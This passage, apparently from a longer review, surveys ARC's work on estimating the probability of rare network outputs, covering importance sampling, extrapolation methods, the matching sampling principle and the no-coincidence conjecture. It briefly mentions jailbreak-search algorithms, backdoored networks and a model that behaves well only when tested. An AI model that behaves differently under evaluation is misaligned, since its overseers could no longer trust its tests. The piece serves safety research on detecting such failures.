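ITGIS still picks the token at each position independently, so it can miss combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the target only when the last two tokens are the same. Sampling those tokens independently can't make all the matching pairs common without also producing many that don't match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this limitation by moving from one text to another, changing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to propose each change, then accepts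 or rejects the change by a rule that makes it spend more time on texts where the target has a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm that searches for "jailbreaks", prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training.

#### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a simple distribution to its internal values or its scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the rare output. They can give an estimate even if none of the sampled inputs produces that output.

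Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler of the two. It mainly uses the margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any token. The example here instead subtracts the highest score among the other tokens, so the target wins whenever the margin is positive. Suppose this margin averages −12 over 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then six standard deviations above the average, and a Gaussian variable gets that high with probability 10^(−9). The largest margin in the sample would typically be only about −4.3, so no run would come close to producing the token. But if the margin really is Gaussian, sampling error in the average and standard deviation typically changes the estimate by only about 30 per cent.

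Everything depends on the shape of the tail, which the sample barely shows:

- The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are heavier. With the same average and standard deviation, it gives a probability of 1.9 × 10^(−5), about 19,000 times higher.
- Suppose one input in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the token. The probability is then at least 10^(−6), but 99 out of 100 samples of this size don't contain the phrase, and the fit still gives 10^(−9).
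- The estimate can also be too high. The sum of 30 independent steps of +1 or −1 looks nearly Gaussian, but six standard deviations is 32.9 and the sum can never exceed 30.

Wu and Hilton's formula has a few adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Fitting them can correct an error that all tokens share, but not an error caused by a trigger phrase that affects only one token.

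Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It splits the vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes its final scores into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target. By sorting the first parts, the method can count these vectors without checking every pair.

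This helps most if the two parts contribute equally to the output. Wu and Hilton work through three cases with Gaussian parts a and b, where the token appears if a weighted sum of them is large enough. For a probability of 10^(−9), the approximate number of runs needed to see the token among the artificial vectors is:

| The token depends on | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| a + b | 32,000 |
| a + 2b | 100,000 |
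| a alone | 1,000,000,000 |

QLD first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. To balance the contributions, it then chooses the direction of the shortest vector that would produce the target. If the vectors were Gaussian, this would be the most likely of all the vectors that produce the target.

#### Which method did best

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss

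p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. They also reported the squared error of the estimates' logarithms, which we can convert into a typical factor by which each method was wrong.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
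| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7.5 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also varied between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS was by far the best method for the "A for American" prompts but worse than both ITGIS and QLD on Spanish text.

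These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods would do in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. Someone who needs such an estimate usually won't have those probabilities.

The budget also gives importance sampling an advantage when there are many targets. ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for every token, so 256 tokens take about 17 million runs, while QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all of them. Plain sampling can also share its runs across tokens, and in 17 million runs a token with probability 10^(−6) would appear about 17 times, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

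When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs than usual, its accuracy improved at first but levelled off below that of importance sampling. The remaining error comes from treating the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody knows how to find an input with a given scrambled output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. They also hope to make dangerous outputs less likely by training models to lower the estimated probability of those outputs. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An extrapolation method could also reduce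 the probability of failures that no search has found.

### A rare-event test with random weights

Extrapolation can be more accurate if the distribution of the network's internal values is derived from its weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests cumulant propagation on this task. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and each neuron in the last layer output 1 if its weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 varies between random networks and is very small in some of them.

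The algorithm kept track of cumulants up to the third order, which include the skewness of each sum. Skewness has a large effect on the tails. For a variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1, a skewness κ changes the Gaussian probability of exceeding t by about

κ/6 · (t² − 1) · φ(t),

where φ is the Gaussian density. At t = 4, a skewness of only 0.1 roughly doubles the probability, from 3.2 × 10^(−5) to 6.5 × 10^(−5).

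Cumulant propagation took about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10^(−4). Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent even for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around 2 × 10^(−6). It beat plain sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

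The test used untrained networks with random weights, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would do better than QLD or MHIS on Wu and Hilton's transformers. In a trained network, skewness could account for only a small part of the deviation from a Gaussian, as with the trigger phrase above.

### Proofs against estimates

| Method | What it returns | Largest networks tested | Smallest probabilities in the tests |
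|---|---|---|---|
| NPAQ | Estimate within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability 1 − δ | Binarised, 51,410 parameters | Running time doesn't depend on the probability |
| CountingProVe | 99% confidence interval | ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons and 5 inputs | About 1% |
| Branch and bound | Certain bounds | ACAS Xu, or 10,000 neurons with 4 inputs | About 0.1% |
| ITGIS and MHIS | Estimate, typically off by a factor of 5 to 8 | Transformer with 4 layers | 10^(−9) |
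| QLD | Estimate, typically off by a factor of 9 | Transformer with 4 layers | 10^(−9) |
| Cumulant propagation | Estimate within about 30% down to 2 × 10^(−6) | Random weights, width 256, 4 hidden layers | About 2 × 10^(−8), with larger errors |

Wu and Hilton's transformers have about 25 million weights in just the table that turns tokens into vectors, nearly 500 times as many as the largest network in the NPAQ tests has in total. The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle for branch and bound than the number of weights. It timed out when the input was eight facts about a person, while a transformer's input has 20 or more tokens, and many positions can hold any of thousands of tokens.

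The small probabilities in the last column have more to do with network size than with rarity. Branch and bound can certify a tiny probability if the network has few inputs and the program can quickly rule out most of the input space. A probability of exactly zero is often the easiest to certify, as in the 90-second proofs for two ACAS Xu networks.

Importance sampling can give a lower bound on an output's probability with high confidence, but not an upper bound. The raw ITGIS estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the Markov argument behind CountingProVe applies to it. The estimate is more than 100 times too high with probability at most 1 per cent, so dividing it by 100 gives a lower bound with 99 per cent confidence. An estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed, so the method gives no matching upper bound, which is the bound that matters for a dangerous output.

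Wu and Hilton could measure the error of their estimates only because their models were small enough to run 4.3 billion times. Checking an estimate of 10^(−12) to within 10 per cent in the same way would take about 10^14 runs. If a model produces a bad output only after a trigger phrase that the search doesn't find and the samples don't contain, importance sampling returns zero and extrapolation returns an estimate based only on ordinary inputs, with no sign in either case that the result is wrong.

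## Could an explanation of the network make up for the hardness?

The hardness proofs assume that an estimator sees only the network's weights. An extra piece of information can make the task easy. For example, in the networks that hide a pseudorandom string, anyone who knows the seed can confirm with a single run that the rare output occurs. ARC hopes that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would help an estimator in a similar way. This hope is difficult to state precisely, because several natural versions are trivially true.

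### The matching sampling principle

ARC gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a 1 is 10^(−18), and plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. Someone who knows about the conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply. With 10^8 runs, each estimate is typically within 10 per cent and the product within about 17 per cent.

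The estimate depends entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If all three held at once on one in 10^12 inputs, the estimate would be a million times too low, and 10^8 runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

The general claim is called the matching sampling principle. Its simplest form is that every network has a short explanation π that lets an estimator compute the average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. This is trivially true, because π can contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remaining input x, and requires accurate estimates for most contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so a short π can't contain all the answers.

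Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c and x are random bits. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error satisfies
E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
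3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The guarantee holds only on average over the context c because c could be a program that the network executes, and π can't explain every such program since it can't depend on c.

ARC's argument for the principle starts from a logical circuit with 100 input bits. Suppose its average output is 0.49, but a simple calculation that treats its gates as independent predicts 0.5. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. A gap this large can't arise by chance among 2^100 unrelated outputs, so the circuit must have some structure that explains it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case π can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output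 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. Then π only needs to list those ten bits, and G can try all the settings.

The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G has time for 512 runs, it can check half of the settings and count the others as 1/2. Its squared error is then typically about 1/8,192, only four times smaller than the 1/2,048 for 512 random runs. No explanation could do much better if the outputs have no further pattern.

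#### Explaining a network while it trains

Because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string s of random bits into weights. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that receives the same s, takes about as long as T and produces π. The error bound has to hold on average over both s and c. If T and E may use unlimited time, T can find the worst possible weights and E the best possible explanation, so this version becomes the original one.

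Access to the training process removes some of the cryptographic obstacles. If T plants a secret key or hides a seed in the network, the random bits that produced the secret are part of s, so E can write it into π. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't apply, because they concern someone who sees only the finished weights.

### How much does the principle demand?

The principle is compatible with #P-hardness, because it allows a large error whenever exact counting would be hard. If a network outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its output is p(1 − p). Always answering zero has squared error p², which satisfies the bound if

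p ≤ ε²/(1 + ε²).

With time for a million runs, an estimator can therefore answer zero for every event rarer than about one in a million. In the example with three conditions, it could answer zero until it had time for about 10^18 runs. The principle never requires the useful estimate of 10^(−18). ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, but the principle doesn't imply this.

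The principle also does not force exact answers at high precision. On n input bits, rounding gives the exact probability if the squared error is below 2^(−2n)/4. Unless the output is constant, its variance is at least 2^(−n)/2, so the bound guarantees this precision only when 1/ε² is above 2^(n+1), which gives the estimator enough time to try every input. If the output is constant, the error must be zero at every ε, but sampling also achieves this with one run.

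#### Without an explanation

A deterministic estimator that met the error bound for every circuit without advice would be a breakthrough. A 0-or-1 output has variance at most 1/4, so setting ε to 1/3 gives an error of at most 1/6. The estimator would therefore solve the circuit acceptance probability problem in polynomial time, which would prove that PromiseBPP equals P. It would take only as long as a constant number of runs of the circuit, whereas PromiseBPP = P allows any polynomial slowdown.

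ARC considers a version without advice, in which c is a random program and θ is empty, but it only requires the error to be small on average. A given k-bit program has weight 2^(−k) in that average, so its squared error can be up to 2^k times the bound. The estimator must eventually get every program right, but this may take exponential time.

#### With a well-chosen seed

If the estimator receives advice, ordinary sampling can satisfy the conditions on time, length and error, as long as the explanation contains good random numbers.

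1. Let x have n bits. Two random n-bit strings a and b are enough to generate up to 2^n sample points, by computing a·i + b for different values of i in a number system with 2^n elements.
2. Each point is uniformly random and any two are independent. The squared error of an average depends only on pairs, so N of these points are on average exactly as accurate as N fully independent ones.
3. At least one choice of a and b does no worse than the average. For each network and each N, there is therefore a fixed pair of strings that satisfies the error bound.
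4. The explanation stores one such pair for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1), which takes 2n² bits. For larger N, the estimator tries every input.

If a network has n inputs and at least n neurons in its first hidden layer, that layer has at least n² weights, so this explanation is short enough. With 784 inputs, 784 neurons and 32-bit weights, the explanation is one sixteenth the size of the layer.

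The train-and-explain version is even easier to satisfy. Because its error bound averages over s, random a and b suffice, and the same pair works for every ε. If s contains 2n bits that training didn't use, E can output those bits as the explanation. The content of the principle therefore depends entirely on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally.

### What does "mechanistic" exclude?

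ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that an estimator must never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, its parts and any object computed from them. It allows the estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine.

The post illustrates the rule with numbers up to 2^30. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 520 that score +1. The scores add up to 40, so sampling gives an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator may assume that scores are +1 or −1 equally often and unrelated to each other. The 1,000 results then give no information about the other numbers, so the estimator divides 40 by 2^30 and returns about 0.00000004.

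This rule excludes the seeded sampler, which treats its sample points as representative. But suppose π also includes the claim that they are representative of this network. If the seed is well chosen, the claim is true, and the estimator can deduce its answer from it. ARC could object that the seed works by accident and gives no information about the network's structure. But formally ruling out such a π would require a definition that separates structure from accident, and finding that definition is most of the original problem.

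### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

ARC doesn't require G to verify π. In the train-and-explain version, the error bound already covers the explanations that E produces, so a separate check would add nothing to the guarantee. Also, some true explanations have no short proof. For example, training might try many random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. An explainer with access to the search can state that the network was chosen this way, but can't give a short proof of it. ARC sees no important difference between this case and one where an all-knowing selector picks the network.

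Checkable explanations would also require more time. Suppose every setting of k bits of weights gives an unrelated random function on n-bit inputs, and someone picks the function whose average is furthest from 1/2. Among 2^k random functions, the largest squared deviation from 1/2 is about 1.4k times the typical one. If the explanation π can only state that the function is random, the estimator's best guess is 1/2. Sampling beats that guess after about 2^n/(1.4k) runs. An estimator allowed k times as much time can try all 2^n inputs. ARC therefore suggests allowing |θ| times as much time for verification, where |θ| is the size of the weights, but doubts that anyone could spend that much time on a real network.

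The case against unverifiable advice is that the guarantee no longer holds when the explanation comes from an untrusted source. A company could deliver a network with a false explanation, and the estimator would return a wrong answer without warning. A client can rule this out by repeating the whole training process, but not if they receive only the finished network. Even when the explainer is honest, a small average squared error over training runs allows large errors on a few of them. And if the explanation π may contain unproven assertions, it is hard to say why it may not assert that a seed is good.

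### The no-coincidence conjecture

A related conjecture gives "explanation" a formal meaning and does require that the explanation can be checked. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC formalises this idea using reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs.

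Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect about 2^n of them to do so. The chance that none does, and so that C has P, is about e^(−2^n), or roughly 10^(−445) for n = 10.

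The conjecture states that a polynomial-time verifier V exists such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

Sampling is useless here because it can't distinguish an output of probability 2^(−n) from one that never occurs. Sampling did work for ARC's first attempt, which concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, because a verifier could recognise nearly all of them by trying a few random inputs. Ordinary random circuits were also a poor choice because many natural kinds almost always compute a constant function, so a constant output is no coincidence.

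#### How it differs from proof

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt this. The connection comes from a reduction that turns any circuit D with n input bits into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z. The new circuit leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips all the bits of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D is unsatisfiable.

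The 99 per cent allows explanations that make P plausible without proving it. ARC's example is a circuit that doesn't touch its first n bits and has no visible pattern in the rest. Only 2^n cases then matter, each with probability 2^(−n), so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept the circuits of this kind for which P holds, and it will probably accept the other 63 per cent too, because it has no way to distinguish them.

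A blog post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption the 1 per cent error rate for wrongly accepted circuits can be made as small as one likes. However, there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so an error rate below one over their number means no errors at all, and the version of the conjecture with no errors is equivalent to NP = coNP.

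#### Is it plausible?

There is little evidence so far. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had a very obvious structure that explained why they had it. Small circuits may be the easy case, however, because they have little room for structure that is hard to find.

Some coincidences need no explanation, because there are so many possible ones that a few will happen by chance. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, proposes to measure the number of possibilities by the length of the statement that describes the coincidence. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true. The principle is meant to cover only coincidences so unlikely that we wouldn't expect to find even one among all the statements of the same length.

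The blog note *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle fails in general but holds, for uninteresting reasons, for many "squishy" systems, roughly those that can be compressed. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. If it is false for a good reason, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense.

#### The conjecture for neural networks

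Stating the conjecture for neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, and ordinary ReLU networks don't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, find that in wide networks the correlation between a network's values on two different inputs shrinks towards zero from layer to layer exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has average zero on a standard Gaussian.

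ReLU has average 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it fails this test. Subtracting that constant from every ReLU output is enough to pass it. We can follow both cases with the formula for the correlation in the next layer:

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| ReLU minus 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

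In a deep ReLU network, even unrelated inputs end up producing nearly proportional values. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation between the values for different inputs eventually falls by about 27 per cent per layer, and the outputs become nearly independent.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a replacement for reversible circuits. The coincidence would be that no input in a large set makes every output negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version of the conjecture is true. The networks it describes are far from practical, because their width may have to grow exponentially with their depth. The proof relies on an approximation from physics that ignores some effects of finite width.

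### Combining two explanations can be #P-hard

Before the matching sampling principle, ARC looked for a general "heuristic estimator" that could take any mathematical expression and any set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the first of these digits is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, though the true sum is 78.

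They wanted an estimator that can't predict its own errors. In one version of this requirement, its current estimate of what it will later estimate must equal its current estimate. But this condition refers to the estimator's own output, so a program could satisfy it by treating questions about its own output as a special case. They therefore tried an objective version, in which the errors must be uncorrelated with simple predictors over some distribution of problems.

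This runs into #P-hardness. Their test problem is the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero, which equals a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

Cov(Z1, Z2)·Cov(Z3, Z4) + Cov(Z1, Z3)·Cov(Z2, Z4) + Cov(Z1, Z4)·Cov(Z2, Z3).

For 20 variables the sum has about 655 million terms. We can use an argument to compute part of it quickly if the terms the argument covers have a regular structure. If two arguments each cover s terms and share o of them, the best linear combination over random covariances multiplies each partial sum by s/(s + o), so we add the partial sums when the arguments share no terms and average them when they share all of them. But finding o is #P-hard, because we can turn a logical formula into two arguments whose common terms correspond to its satisfying assignments. One argument covers all truth assignments, and the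 other covers all ways to satisfy each clause separately.

Christiano and colleagues prove that estimating the overlap by sampling gives a good approximate combination of the arguments in many cases. Their algorithm can take exponential time when the arguments are nearly identical. They leave open whether a better algorithm exists, and conjecture that no polynomial-time method can combine such arguments exactly.

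Their other test problem, the permanent, suggests that the requirement is flawed. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the row sums give an estimate of 10.5, the column sums give 12, and the total of all entries gives 12.5. A natural way to combine these is 10.5 × 12/12.5 = 10.08, which is close to the true value of 10. But this combination violates the requirement. The linear combination that satisfies it sometimes gives negative estimates for matrices with no negative entries. Christiano and colleagues gave up on the objective version partly for this reason and partly because the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary.

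They also found no good way to handle cherry-picked arguments. An argument that computes only the positive terms of a sum can be correct at every step and still give a badly misleading estimate. The matching sampling principle avoids some of these questions because it requires one explanation per network and compares the result with sampling, but someone still has to show how such an explanation could work.

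### A network with one trained layer

ARC's most concrete attempt concerns a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and gradient descent trains the second layer. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here, because training can make high-order cumulants large.

The proposed explanation describes the network as a polynomial in its inputs. It lists the polynomial's coefficients as a series of tables, with one table for each degree. From these tables one can calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the value that enters the final activation function, and from those the average output. Take a polynomial of degree 2,

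f(x) = b·x + x·Ax − trace(A),

where x is a vector of standard Gaussian inputs, b a list of coefficients and A a symmetric table. Its mean is 0, its variance is |b|² + 2·trace(A²), and its third-order cumulant is 6·b·Ab + 8·trace(A³). Each term multiplies several copies of the tables together. With higher degrees, there are infinitely many terms.

The tables fit within the permitted explanation length if the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² neurons, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them during training. Because the tables also depend on the first layer's weights, this approach suits the version in which the explainer has access to the whole training process better than the one in which the first layer is an unknown context.

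Adding up the infinite series is the unsolved part. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator can do it by brute force in the time allowed. For moderate widths, ARC was still looking in 2025 for a way to recognise which terms are negligible. Even a complete solution would cover only networks in which half the layers are untrained.

### What is still missing

ARC has long regarded finding explanations as the weakest point of its plan. In an early post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it called this step a natural candidate for the main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to think the step was feasible. In its 2026 account, ARC says it still doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

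ARC's current guess is that explaining a network should mean compressing it. A network with unusual behaviour must have a shorter description than a typical one, and a program that rebuilds the network from that description might reveal what is unusual about it. An estimator that works for all incompressible networks could then be applied to the description. But ARC hasn't shown that every structure relevant to the output can be compressed efficiently, or that an explainer could find the compression as fast as training finds the network.

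Real data add another difficulty because nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a language model. ARC proposes to learn the input distribution from samples and analyse only the network mechanistically. It argues that training may have optimised the network to look good, whereas the data have not been optimised in a comparable way. ARC says it has spent very little time on the details.

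The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he asks which facts an explanation may take for granted. "Obama" often follows "Barack", and this is a brute fact about the data that needs no explanation. One could also treat a model's good behaviour whenever it is tested as a brute fact, but then the explanation would miss a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi sees no principled way to decide which facts need explaining. He also doubts that an explainer with limited resources would use them on the dangerous behaviour when there are so many harmless details to explain.

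In a 2026 reply, ARC abandons part of the earlier position. It now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the games. Unstructured details would add to the estimator's running time instead of the explanation's length. ARC would prefer the facts about the data to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

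This answer makes the claim easier to test but the task harder, as the ARC researcher acknowledged in the reply. Another ARC researcher had already conceded that no realistic application can avoid the question of brute facts, and also worried that noise in the calculation could obscure the estimate for a very rare event. The error bound in the matching sampling principle does not prevent that. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond to ARC's update in detail.
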